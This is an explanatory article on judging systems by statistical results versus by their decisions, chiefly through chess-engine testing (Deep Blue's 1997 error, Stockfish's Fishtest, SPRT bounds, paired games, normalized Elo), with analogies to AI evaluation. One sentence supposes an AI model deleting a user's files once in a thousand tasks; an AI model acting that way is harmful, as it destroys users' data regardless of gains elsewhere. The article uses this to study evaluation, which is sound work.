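# Judging systems by statistical results instead of by their decisions: chess engines and AI safety

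## What is the difference between judging results and judging decisions?

A chess engine is a program that takes a board position and returns a move. Developers improve engines through many small changes. For the strongest engines, they accept or reject each change by having the new version play thousands of games and counting the points, so nobody has to decide whether the new moves are good. This is outcome-based evaluation, which judges a system only by its results, such as games won or tests passed. Process-based evaluation judges a system by the steps or decisions that led to the result. Developers of AI models have the same choice between counting the tasks a model completes and reading through how it did them.

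A player can make a bad move and still win, so judging a game by its result can lead to a different verdict from judging the decisions made in it. This happened in the second game of the six-game match between IBM's chess machine Deep Blue and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov, and he resigned, but the next day his team told him that the final position was a draw. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) explains that Deep Blue made a critical error near the end, which allowed Kasparov a perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opposing king cannot escape. Kasparov missed it too.

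The verdict on that move is disputed. In a forum thread, *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, one contributor reports that Kasparov's later book calls the final position lost after all, and another replies that the saving move still draws. If the saving move does draw, what Deep Blue's programmers should have concluded from the game depends on how the machine chose its own move.

### How an engine chooses a move

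A chess engine searches possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. It tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, building a tree of possible continuations. The tree grows far too fast to follow to the end of the game, so at some depth the program stops and applies an evaluation function. This function turns a position into a number, positive if the engine's side stands better. The program then carries the numbers back up the tree, assuming each side picks its best option. Suppose the opponent has two replies to move A, worth +0.9 and −0.5, and two replies to move B, worth +0.1 and +0.3. The opponent would choose the reply worth −0.5 after A and the one worth +0.1 after B, so the engine plays B. Real programs save time by skipping branches that look unpromising or cannot affect the choice.

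Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second. Stockfish, today's leading engine, can examine over 500 million on the best hardware as of version 18, according to its developers. Stockfish once evaluated positions partly by rules hand-written by programmers. In version 16.1, the Stockfish team removed those rules and left evaluation entirely to neural networks, whose numerical settings come from training on examples. The team scales the resulting evaluation to game results, so that 100 centipawns, nominally the worth of one pawn, means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent.

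The depth at which a search stops is its horizon, and Schaeffer and Plaat place the perpetual check slightly beyond Deep Blue's. A small experiment, reported by Hartston (1997) in his newspaper column, *Chess*, supports them. Deep Blue's team later entered the saving queen move, and after several minutes the machine evaluated the position as a draw. With that move already on the board, the search didn't have to look as far ahead.

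A decision of this kind leaves no argument for a reviewer to read. At its usual three minutes a move, Deep Blue based its choice on some 36 billion positions and the numbers attached to them. A reviewer has to judge the move from outside, and the same match shows how badly that can go. Earlier in the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to grab pawns and made quiet moves that Kasparov found so refined that he suspected human help. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) found that the leading engines of 2015 all chose the first of those moves, and that one of them also rated the rejected alternative as sound, provided that White followed it up correctly. Schaeffer and Plaat give the ordinary explanation that the machine searched for about 15 minutes and its original choice turned out worse than it had first appeared. In the first game, Deep Blue had made another strange move, which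 its designers later attributed to a bug. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston recounts the argument that Kasparov took that move for a sign of superior intelligence.

### Reviewing code, reviewing moves and counting results

"Checking" an engine can mean any of three activities. One is reviewing code, which means reading and testing the program itself. This catches faults such as playing an illegal move because the program has confused two positions in its memory, or crashing when told to search for a negative amount of time. *Proper Engine Testing*, a guide for engine authors, lists both from experience. Reviewing code can also catch a fault in the evidence for a change. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026), a page on one development version of Stockfish, records that the contributor Robert Nurnberg withdrew a change in May 2026 because the two links supporting it concerned different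 code. Counting wins would not have exposed the mix-up, since the games themselves may have been sound.

Reviewing a program's moves is process-based evaluation, because it judges the choices the program made in play, while counting its results is outcome-based evaluation. Code review is neither, because it examines how people built the program and doesn't show what the program will decide. Correct code can implement an idea that makes the engine weaker. According to the guide, this is because an engine's features all interact, so a change may help in the few positions its author looked at and fail in many more.

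After Deep Blue's error, its programmers could have made it follow sequences of checks further, and it might then have found the draw. But this would have left less time to search other lines, and only games could show whether the change improved its play overall. The programmers could learn where the search had stopped short by analyzing the move, but they could learn almost nothing about that from the win. Schaeffer and Plaat were untroubled by the error, asking "Who cares if there was a minor flaw in the game?" and observing that most classic games contain many.

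### Elo and the noise in a match

Developers report results in Elo, a rating scale on which a difference in points corresponds to an expected score. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. In the formula that the mathematics magazine Plus sets out, a player rated d points above the opponent has

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 100 Elo points raises a player's expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. When the ratings are close, the expected score rises almost linearly with the lead, by ln(10)/1600, or about 0.00144, per Elo point. At that rate, one extra Elo point yields about one extra game point in 700 games.

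The formula is a model, and human results have differed from its predictions. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) cites an analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 in which scores did not follow the official rating tables. The federation compressed its rating system in March 2024 to bring the tables and scores back into agreement. This problem does not arise in a match between two engines, because the Elo figure only restates their score against each other.

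Chance easily hides a difference of 0.14 percentage points. How easily depends on the standard deviation, which measures how far single results scatter around their average. For top engines a typical figure is about 0.236 points per game. Averaging over n games divides the scatter by the square root of n, and a 95% margin of error is 1.96 times what remains:

margin = 1.96 × 0.236 / √n.

For a margin of ±1 Elo, the left side is 0.00144, so √n is about 321 and n is about 103,000 games. Halving the margin takes four times as many games. A margin of ±10 Elo needs only about a thousand, so a large improvement can be detected in far fewer games than a small one.

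The figure of 0.236 already includes the saving from counting games in pairs. Engine testers play each starting position twice, swapping colours for the second game, and count the two games as one unit with five possible scores, from two losses to two wins. If the position favours White, each engine has that advantage once, so it largely cancels. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, counting in pairs saves substantial resources on Fishtest, the volunteer network that tests changes to Stockfish.

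Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* reports 50,000 games between Stockfish and a copy of it with endgame tablebases, which list the correct result for every position with few pieces. The plain version scored 49.82%, a deficit of 1.26 Elo with a margin of ±1.46. Treating the games as unrelated would give a standard deviation of 0.37 and a margin of about ±2.3 Elo. Using the pair counts lowers the standard deviation to 0.24, which gives the ±1.46 margin. Even with this smaller margin, the match did not establish at 95% confidence that the tablebases helped.

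Engines that draw less often need more games to test to the same precision. *Proper Engine Testing* works through a test of 4,186 games in which the new version came out 13.87 Elo ahead, with a margin of ±7.58. That was enough to show that the new version was stronger, but the true gain could plausibly have been 7 Elo or 21. The scatter was about 0.36 points per game, and at that level narrowing the margin to ±1 Elo would take some 240,000 games. Deep Blue's 3½–2½ victory was historic, but it was a very weak measurement of who was stronger, because a 58% score over six games has a margin of at least 30 percentage points either way.

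### Outcome bias, and what averages hide

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Success would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven had also shown the bias.

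The students may have judged reasonably, because a death can be fair evidence of a bad decision if the physician knew something that the description left out. Baron and Hershey removed that possibility with gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man gives up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing.

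Twenty students are a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the effect again when it repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The effect was larger than in the original study, and it appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not matter.

A developer who throws out a patch (a proposed change to a program's code or network) because it lost one well-played game makes this mistake. Baron and Hershey allow that outcomes can teach something over a sequence of similar decisions, as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually shows how many of its cards are red. A match of 100,000 games is such a sequence. They also think that judging by results makes most sense when the judge has little other information, especially if the decision makers have a motive to deceive.

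A good average can hide very bad decisions. Suppose a patch makes an engine throw away one game in every thousand, and that it would otherwise have averaged half a point in those games. This lowers its score by 0.05 percentage points, or about a third of an Elo point. If the patch gains 2 Elo everywhere else, it passes as an improvement, and a match of 100,000 games, with its margin of ±1 Elo, could not reveal the fault. Accepting the patch may be right for a chess engine, because every loss counts the same and gains elsewhere can make up for it. That reasoning fails when some mistakes are worse than others. If an AI model deletes a user's files once in a thousand tasks, being slightly faster at the other 999 does not make up for it.

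### Evaluating a system and training it

Developers must choose between judging results and judging decisions both when they train a system and when they evaluate it. Training changes the system so that it does better by some measure, while evaluation measures a version that already exists. Developers may use different measures for the two, so whether to reward a language model's steps or its final answers in training is a separate question from how to test the finished model.

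The Stockfish team trained Stockfish 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions, which it had rescored with a strong network from another engine, Leela. Training on scores for single positions is much closer to judging decisions than to counting wins. The team then measured the new release by its games against Stockfish 18, where it gained up to 44 Elo and won more than three pairs of games for every pair it lost. A larger network might get a better training score by matching Leela's scores more closely, yet do worse in games because it takes longer to evaluate each position and leaves less time for search.

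## How does Stockfish decide whether to keep a change?

The Stockfish team adopts a new network, or almost any other change that affects how the engine searches, only after it does well in test games. The project's rules for contributors, *CONTRIBUTING.md*, require anyone who proposes such a change to link to its test results on Fishtest, which has run games on volunteers' computers since 2013. By November 2026 those computers had played over 10.3 billion games, using more than 20,900 years of processor time.

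### A patch's route through Fishtest

A contributor first copies the public source code and makes one small change to it. In Stockfish's guide for newcomers, *Creating my first test*, the team asks contributors to test each idea separately, because a good idea could make up for a bad one in a shared test and both would pass. The team calls a patch that adds ten or more lines a "hippopotamus" and asks contributors to look for a smaller version.

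The contributor then compiles the program and runs its built-in benchmark, which counts the positions the engine searches. This count serves as the version's signature because a change to the search normally changes the count. The contributor enters the signature and a short description in a web form to add the patch to the queue.

According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, each of the volunteers' machines then downloads the source code of the current Stockfish and the patched version, along with an opening book, which is a set of starting positions for the test games. It compiles the two programs, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results. A central server adds up the results from all the machines and ends the test once the combined results are decisive.

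A patch must pass two rounds of games. In the first, each engine has 10 seconds for the whole game plus 0.1 seconds for every move it makes. A patch that passes goes on to longer games, with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* estimates that one processor core plays a short game in about half a minute and a long one in about three minutes, so the short games screen out weak patches using about a sixth of the computing time per game. If the patch passes again, the maintainers review its code and decide whether to merge it into the main version.

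A network by Joost VandeVondele, which the team merged in November 2025, went through this process. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025), it won 30,291 of 114,880 short games and lost 29,851, then won 29,115 of 113,268 long games and lost 28,634. It was ahead by about 1.3 Elo in short games and 1.5 in long ones, each with a margin of error of about 1 Elo. The only evidence for the network in the short games was 440 more wins than losses, or one for every 261 games, which nobody watching could have noticed.

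### When a test stops

Large differences in strength show up in far fewer games than small ones, so any fixed number of games would be too many for some patches and too few for others. Fishtest therefore uses a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which continues until the evidence favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough. The statistician Abraham Wald published the method in 1945, and its first use was in factory quality control.

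The tester names two possible differences in strength between the patched version and the current one. Under the hypothesis H0, the true difference equals the lower of the two figures, and under H1 it equals the higher. Every result is slightly more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a win has a probability of 26.0% under H0 and 26.1% under H1. Each win then adds ln(0.261/0.260), or about 0.004, to a running total, and each loss subtracts a similar amount. This total is the log-likelihood ratio, or LLR:

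LLR = sum over all results of ln(probability under H1 / probability under H0).

The test ends when the LLR reaches an upper or a lower limit. Both limits depend on the error rates the designers will tolerate. Suppose the patch passes as soon as the results so far are A times as probable under H1 as under H0. Every sequence of results that ends in a pass is then at least A times as probable under H1, so the overall chance of passing is also at least A times as high. Fishtest's designers wanted a patch to pass 95% of the time if H1 is true and 5% of the time if H0 is true, so A can be at most 0.95/0.05, or 19. The upper limit is ln(19), or 2.94, and the same argument with the hypotheses exchanged gives a lower limit of −2.94. The LLR can go slightly past a limit before the test stops, but each game changes it so little that this hardly affects the error rates.

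The two figures that define the hypotheses are the test's bounds. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Stockfish's bounds, and test records from 2026 show the same values:

| Purpose of the test | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Show a gain in strength | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
| Rule out a loss (non-regression test) | −1.75 and 0.25 | −1.75 and 0.25 |

The units are normalized Elo, which is Elo adjusted for how much results vary. In Stockfish's current long games, one normalized point equals a little under half an ordinary Elo point.

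The error rates of 5% apply only to patches whose true strength lies exactly on a bound. For other patches, treating the LLR as a random walk gives a good approximation:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + 19^(−h)),

where h is the patch's distance from the midpoint of the bounds, divided by half the gap between them. A patch that changes nothing has a 5% chance of passing the short test for gains and a 1.2% chance of passing the long one. It gets through both about once in 1,700 attempts. A patch worth 1 normalized point at both speeds gets through about 9% of the time, one worth 2 points 77% of the time, and one worth 3 points almost always. The procedure throws away many small but real improvements in return for keeping out nearly all worthless ones. The guide for newcomers puts the same standard in terms of speed: a patch whose only effect is to make the program 1% faster has an 85% chance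 of passing.

Sequential testing also requires fewer games on average. With bounds 2 points apart, the same approximation gives an average of about 160,000 games for a patch whose true strength equals either bound. A patch halfway between them takes about 262,000, and one that weakens the engine by 10 points takes about 16,000. A match of fixed length with the same error rates would always take about 327,000 games.

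These error rates hold only if nobody interferes with the stopping rule. The team tells contributors not to stop a standard test by hand unless they find a critical bug very early and want to resubmit. Anyone may watch the LLR, because the limits account for continual checking, but stopping a test when the LLR looks good would let more bad patches through. The team also advises giving up on an idea after four or five attempts, because each new version is another chance for a bad patch to pass by luck. Contributors may combine at most two trivial patches that each narrowly failed and test them together.

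### Why the games come in pairs

The new version can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points from each pair of games with colours swapped. A win and a loss count the same as two draws.

A test record from August 2026 shows how much the pairing saves. The contributor Guy Vreuls had written a change to help Stockfish find forced checkmates. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026), his version played 253,488 long games against the current one, winning 65,927, losing 65,943 and drawing 121,618. The results by pair were:

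| Points from the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95 |
| ½ | 27,128 |
| 1 | 72,307 |
| 1½ | 27,126 |
| 2 | 88 |

More than half of the individual games had a winner, yet one engine won both games in only 183 of 126,744 pairs. In most of the decisive games, the opening had probably given one colour a large advantage, which the other engine then had in the return game. The standard deviation is 0.361 points per game if all the games are treated as unrelated, but 0.233 if it is calculated from the pair totals. The number of games needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a test that ignored the pairs would need about 2.4 times as many games.

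The saving depends on the two results in a pair tending to offset each other. In the August test, their correlation was about −0.58. In *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, a TalkChess forum discussion, Michel reported that the correlation on Fishtest was real and quite strong, but he was unsure of its cause. It might come entirely from openings that favour one side by different amounts, or partly from the two engines being nearly identical. The test doesn't depend on the cause, because the counts already include the effect.

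Fishtest's developers choose openings that favour one side. From a level position, two versions of Stockfish would usually draw both games of a pair, which wouldn't show which version was stronger. When White starts close to winning, a slight difference in strength can decide whether a game ends in a win or a draw.

The developers checked this choice by having Stockfish play against a copy of itself that had less time, so they knew which copy was stronger. They then compared how clearly the difference in strength showed up with different opening books. According to the FAQ, matches of 60,000 games with a 30% difference in time worked well and showed that unbalanced books were better for testing engines.

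### Normalized Elo

The opening book affects how many games end in a draw, which is a problem for any test with bounds in ordinary Elo. Draws pull scores towards 50%, which shrinks the Elo difference between two engines, and they make the results vary less. With the same bounds, a patch might therefore need to be a larger improvement to pass with one book than with another, and the test might take a different number of games.

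Normalized Elo measures the lead in units of the scatter. Let t be the average score minus 0.5, divided by the standard deviation per game. Then

normalized Elo = t × 800 / ln(10), or about 347.4 × t.

With this factor, small differences in normalized and ordinary Elo are equal when there are no draws and the openings are perfectly balanced, because the standard deviation is then 0.5 points. For other standard deviations, the ordinary Elo difference is the normalized one multiplied by twice the standard deviation. If nine in ten games from balanced openings were drawn, the standard deviation would be 0.158, and 5 normalized Elo points would equal only 1.58 ordinary ones. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, the expected length of a test with normalized bounds depends only on the bounds, whatever the opening book or draw rate.

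The adjustment makes tests equally long, but the ordinary Elo a patch must gain still varies. In the August test, twice the standard deviation was 0.466, so the bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 corresponded to a loss of 0.82 ordinary Elo and a gain of 0.12.

### A change that passed with more losses than wins

Vreuls's version lost 16 more games than it won, and it passed. The arithmetic of the LLR shows why.

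A hypothesis such as "the patch loses 1.75 normalized points" does not by itself fix the probability of each of the five pair totals. Many different sets of probabilities would fit it. Fishtest handles this with a generalized SPRT, which replaces the unknown quantities with the values that best fit the results while still agreeing with the hypothesis. Over many games the answer comes very close to a simple formula, which treats scores as following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the average score is μ0 under H0 and μ1 under H1, a single score x contributes

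[(x − μ0)² − (x − μ1)²] / (2σ²) = (μ1 − μ0)(x − (μ0 + μ1)/2) / σ².

Summing this over N games and expressing every score as a t, its distance from 0.5 in standard deviations, gives

LLR ≈ N (t1 − t0) (t − (t0 + t1)/2),

where t0 and t1 are the two bounds, each divided by 347.4. For the August test:

- The average score was (65,927 + ½ × 121,618) / 253,488, which is 0.499968.
- The standard deviation was 0.2329, so t was −0.000032 / 0.2329, or −0.00014.
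- The bounds gave t0 = −0.00504 and t1 = 0.00072. The gap between them was 0.00576 and their midpoint was −0.00216.

The LLR is therefore about 253,488 × 0.00576 × 0.00202, or 2.95. This matches the value in the test record and is just above the limit of 2.94.

The sign of the LLR depends on which side of the midpoint the score falls. Here the midpoint was a loss of about 0.35 ordinary Elo. Vreuls's version did better than that, losing by 0.02 Elo with a margin of ±0.63, which makes a loss as large as 0.82 Elo implausible. An exactly level match would have passed after about 237,000 games. Under the bounds for gains, the same results would give an LLR of −6.5, and the test would have failed long before all those games were played.

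The team mainly intends this more lenient test for simplifications, which remove code or make it clearer. Shorter code is easier to understand and change, so the team accepts it without proof that it makes the engine stronger. Contributors who add code to make the engine stronger do have to prove that it works. Daniel Monroe's simplification of one condition passed in much the same way as Vreuls's change. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1029* (2025), the simplified version won 65,854 long games and lost 65,873.

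By the formula for passing chances, a change with no effect on strength has about a 90% chance of passing each round and an 81% chance of passing both. A change that actually weakened Stockfish by 0.35 Elo in long games would pass the long-game round half the time, so the tolerance lets in some changes that make the engine slightly weaker.

Vreuls's patch helped the engine find checkmates, a benefit the game score might not show, and the test only had to establish that the patch did no appreciable harm to the engine's results. The patch was not a simplification, but the team also allows non-regression tests for bug fixes and other special cases if contributors discuss them and get approval first. Without that rule, according to the guide, people might make the easier test "their preferred toy". The easier test still takes a lot of computing time. Vreuls's version had already played 203,424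 short games, and at the FAQ's rates a single processor core would have needed about 600 days for the two rounds.

### Why short games are not enough

A patch can help in fast games and hurt in slower ones. In 2012, the year before Fishtest began, a Stockfish developer withdrew one such patch and recorded its scores in the note explaining the decision, now available as Next Chess Move's *Temporary revert previous patch*. In very fast games, with 4 seconds for 40 moves and a small increment, the patched version won 2,503 games, lost 2,146 and drew 5,581. With 20 seconds for the game and the same increment, it won 321, lost 373 and drew 1,141.

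The developer reported these results as +12 Elo in the faster games and −10 Elo in the slower ones. The log has no pair counts, so the margins of error, ±4.5 Elo for the faster games and ±9.8 for the slower ones, assume the games were independent. The loss in the slower games was barely distinguishable from no change. The difference between the two speeds was clearer, at 22 Elo with a margin of about ±11.

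The patch traded accuracy for speed. The developer explained that any increase in speed helps in fast games, while accuracy matters more in slower ones. An engine with almost no time gains a lot by searching slightly further ahead. With more time, it already searches that far, and errors in its evaluation matter more. The developer suggested using fast games to test patches that don't affect speed, and longer games to test those that trade accuracy for speed. Because Fishtest uses two rounds, nobody has to decide in advance which kind of patch it is.

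The opposite case also occurs. The team merged a change in November 2025 that had failed its short test. The record in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) gives the counts from which these estimates come:

| Type of game | Games | Estimated Elo change |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 108,320 | −0.3 ± 1.1 |
| Long | 43,272 | +2.6 ± 1.5 |
| Very long | 22,714 | +4.0 ± 2.0 |
| Very long, on several processor threads | 11,868 | +7.2 ± 2.7 |

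Estimates from passing tests tend to be too high, so the figures in the lower rows probably overstate the improvement. The pattern is still hard to explain by luck, because the estimate rises at each step. Under the standard procedure, the contributor would have given up after the short games. For patches like this, the team allows tests at 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds per move, or on eight threads, if the author expects the patch to do better with more thinking time.

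Longer games are closer to the conditions in which people use a strong engine for serious analysis, but they take too much computing time to be the first test of every idea. The two rounds are a compromise, and presumably some patches that would help only in very long games fail without anyone discovering their value.

### Letting results choose the numbers

Stockfish contains many numerical constants, such as those that control how deeply it searches an unpromising move. A contributor could guess a better value, but testing each guess might take hundreds of thousands of games. Fishtest offers simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method that uses game results to choose the values.

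Suppose a constant currently has the value 100. The tuner makes one version with 110 and another with 90, and the two play a pair of games. It then moves the constant slightly towards the value that did better:

new value = old value + c × r × (wins − losses).

Here c is the offset of 10, r sets the size of the step, and the wins and losses are those of the version with the higher value. If r is 0.002 and that version scores one win and one draw, the constant moves from 100 to 100.02. The tuner repeats this for thousands of pairs, shrinking c and r as it goes so that the value can change in larger steps at first and settle with smaller ones later.

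With many constants, the tuner shifts all of them at once, each randomly up or down, so every pair of games provides some evidence about every constant. The evidence from a single pair is very weak, because a shift that helped gets the same credit as one that happened to be in the winning version. Over thousands of pairs, accidental credit tends to cancel out, while credit for a real advantage accumulates. The guide warns that tuning many constants together produces a lot of random movement, and that a constant the engine rarely uses may hardly move at all.

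Some of the movement in the tuned values is always noise, so they still have to pass ordinary tests. In May 2026 the team merged constants that contributor FauziAkram had tuned for very long games. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026), the new values passed two tests in very long games, one with 78,172 games and the other with 44,360. In 55,742 short games they scored 1.5 Elo worse than the old ones, with a margin of ±1.5. The team accepted a probable small loss in short games in exchange for a gain in very long ones.

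### Checking the volunteers' machines

Fishtest's statistics rely on each pair result having the same probability on every machine. A computer that is faulty or busy with other work could break that assumption and distort a test, so Fishtest uses a chi-squared test to compare each machine's results with the average. For each category, this test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides it by the expected count, then adds up the results.

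In the August test, 57% of pairs were level, so a machine that played 1,000 pairs should have had about 570 level ones. If it reported only 400, that category alone would add 170²/570, or about 51, to its deviation, whereas chance would add less than 1 on average. The server shows each machine's deviation in green, yellow or red. According to the FAQ, one large deviation may be an accident, but a machine that produces them regularly may be a cause for concern. This check can only find machines that differ from the rest, so it would miss a fault that every machine shared.

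### What the reviewers decide

A patch that passes both rounds still needs a maintainer's approval. According to the guide, a complicated patch must bring a large benefit. Reviewers check whether the code is clean and works with different compilers, and whether the author has explained the idea and linked to the test results. The guide's checklist for contributors does not cover whether the engine's new moves are good, which the project considers settled by the test games.

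Reviewers rely more on their own judgement when a change doesn't affect how the engine plays. Reorganized code may need to be tested in games to confirm that it hasn't introduced crashes or slowed the program down, but games can't show whether the code is easier to read. The guide says that such decisions are subjective and asks contributors not to take a rejection personally.

The maintainers can also accept a patch that failed. In November 2025 they merged one that had passed its short test but then won 19,423 long games and lost 19,519, ending with an LLR of −3.10. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) also reports that the patched version found 3,437 forced mates in a set of 6,554 positions, against 3,337 for the current version, which is probably why they wanted it. The long games showed neither a gain nor a serious loss. The estimated change was −0.4 Elo with a margin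 of ±1.1, and under non-regression bounds the same games would have given an LLR of about −0.3, far from either limit. The maintainers had to decide whether finding more mates was worth a possible small loss of strength.

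## Why did engine developers stop relying on their judgement of the moves?

Before computers were fast enough to play thousands of test games, engine developers had much less evidence. They played short matches, asked strong players about the program's moves, and tested the program on positions with a known best move. A match of 100 games has a margin of error of about ±49 Elo if the standard deviation of results is 0.36 points per game. At four hours a game, such a match would also have taken one computer more than two weeks.

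### Positions with known answers

A set of test positions, or test suite, gave a quicker answer. The developer ran the engine on each position for a fixed time and counted how often it chose the right move. According to *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, a suite from 1982 was for a decade the only systematic published way to assess chess programs. Developers also used suites to tune engines. One method was to take positions the engine could already solve and adjust the search to solve them faster, on the assumption that faster solving meant greater strength.

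Frenchman Pierre Nolot compiled a test suite of 11 positions from real games, chosen because they were too hard for the computers of his day. In one, from a 1990 game between Kasparov and Karpov, White wins by sacrificing a knight. A dedicated chess computer, the Novag Diablo 68000, took seven and a half months to choose the sacrifice, and even then it wrongly rated White's position as worse and chose the move to reach a draw. A test that counts only correct moves would have marked this answer as correct. A 2021 version of Stockfish identified the move as strong in about a second.

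Sometimes the official answer was not the best move. In another of Nolot's positions, his solution is a knight move that wins, but Stockfish later found a different knight move that is much stronger, and an engine that played it would have failed the test.

The suites also became too easy for engines. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, solved 297 of 299 positions from Fred Reinfeld's book *Win at Chess*, so a better engine could score almost no higher. Suite positions are also unusual because each has one clearly best move, often a surprising sacrifice, whereas in most positions an engine has to choose between several moves of nearly equal value.

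A contributor to the forum thread *Are the WAC300 positions still a valuable test* explains that people ran test suites because they could not play enough games at a speed that still gave meaningful play. The contributor credits Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, with the insight that large numbers of very fast games work better.

### The year after Fishtest began

In the twelve months after Fishtest began in 2013, Stockfish gained about 120 Elo and rose to the top of the major rating lists. That gain meant an expected score of 67% against the version from a year earlier. When Fishtest launched, one forum member predicted a gain of 200 Elo within 12 to 18 months. Marco Costalba, who then maintained Stockfish, expected much less. He thought it more important that anyone could now see which ideas had worked and which had not (mcostalba, *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*).

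The blog post *Stockfish Progression* measured Stockfish's growth in strength using one development version from each month plus the official releases. Every version played every other version 100 times, for a total of 159,600 games. Discussing the results in *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, Laskos put the average gain at about 10 Elo a month, with margins of error of 6 to 7 Elo for each version.

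The switch from judgement to results cannot explain all of the 120 Elo gain, because Stockfish's developers were already counting results. The patch they withdrew in 2012 had played 10,230 games at one speed alone. Fishtest greatly increased the number of games. Soon after the launch, its creator, Gary Linscott, reported in the launch thread that up to six computers had played over 400,000. Fishtest also let anyone with an idea submit a test. The gain came from more games and more contributors together, and nobody ran an experiment to separate their effects.

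Two rival engines, Komodo and Houdini, almost matched Stockfish's progress, according to Laskos. They are a poor comparison group for judging Fishtest's effect, because Laskos notes that good testing tools had become widely available, and *Stockfish Progression* reports that successful ideas from Fishtest influenced other engines. Houdini's developer wrote in the launch thread that a couple of cheap servers could play 100,000 games a day. He called mass testing "a necessary evil" and said that the real challenge was to find ideas that make a program stronger. People still had to think of the changes tested on Fishtest, and the games replaced only their judgement about which ones to keep.

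### What a reviewer can see in the games

The best argument for counting results is how small the effects are. A patch worth 1 Elo yields one extra point in about 700 games. At 60 moves a game, the engine makes 42,000 decisions in those games. The patch may change thousands of them, mostly without affecting the result. A reviewer would have to find the few changes that improved a result and subtract the few that worsened one.

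In April 2013 the Stockfish developer Joona Kiiski doubled the influence of one of the tables that guide the search, calling this a "very unorthodox idea". NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20130403-1714* records 2,278 wins, 2,157 losses and 8,972 draws, or one more win than loss for every 111 games. The estimated gain was 3.14 ± 3.4 Elo. A reviewer with conventional views might have rejected the idea at once, but the games moderately supported it. Under Fishtest's current bounds for gains, these results would give a log-likelihood ratio of only about 1, and the test would have continued.

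Plausibility is a poor guide because contributors normally submit only ideas they find plausible, and most of those have little or no effect. A rule that rewards attacks on the king may sound sensible, but the search may already find good attacks without it, and applying the rule takes time. Successful changes usually add little playing strength. Stockfish 11 gained 50 Elo from hundreds of improvements, according to its release notes. Even if there were only 200, the average gain was a quarter of an Elo point.

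The engine is also much stronger than anyone who might review its moves. The Stockfish team estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could play the human world champion on equal terms with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds to the champion's two hours. Advice from another engine may not make up the difference. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world, played two games against Stockfish with help from an older version of Rybka. He lost one and drew the other, though two games are very little evidence. When a grandmaster dislikes one of Stockfish's moves, the grandmaster is now more likely to have missed something than the engine is.

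### Rating players by their moves

Judging moves can work much better when an engine grades thousands of them. This method can also compare players who never met, which game results cannot do directly. In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) compared fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz in 1886 to Vladimir Kramnik, by analysing more than 37,000 positions from their title matches with the engine Crafty. For each position, they subtracted Crafty's evaluation of the champion's move from its evaluation of the move it rated highest. A player's score was the average of these differences, in pawns.

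José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average error, but he tended to reach simple positions, in which all players make fewer mistakes. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first. Kramnik also had the best performance in a single match, with an average error of 0.0903 pawns per move against Kasparov in 2000.

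Averaging errors in pawns has another weakness. As *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out, losing half a pawn in a winning position is very different from losing it in an equal one. The same mistake may lose the game from an equal position but have no effect on the result from a winning one.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, developed a method that deals with some of these problems. It predicts how likely a player of a given skill is to choose each move. In the version that Regan (2023), in *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, describes, p₁ is the probability of playing the engine's first choice and pᵢ that of playing another move, which loses a scaled amount δ by comparison. The two are related by

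log(pᵢ) / log(p₁) = exp((δ/s)^c).

The parameter s measures the player's sensitivity to differences in value, and a lower s means finer judgement. The parameter c measures consistency in avoiding tactical mistakes. Suppose there are only two moves, and the worse one loses exactly s in value. The formula gives the better move a probability of about 67%. If c is 0.5, a player with half that s would find the better move about 73% of the time.

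An Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR) is an Elo rating calculated from this model. The program finds the values of s, c and the other parameters that best fit the player's moves. It then calculates how much a virtual player with those values would lose per move in a fixed set of 150 reference games, and converts that loss into a rating. Using the same reference games for everyone stops players from getting high ratings just because their own positions were easy.

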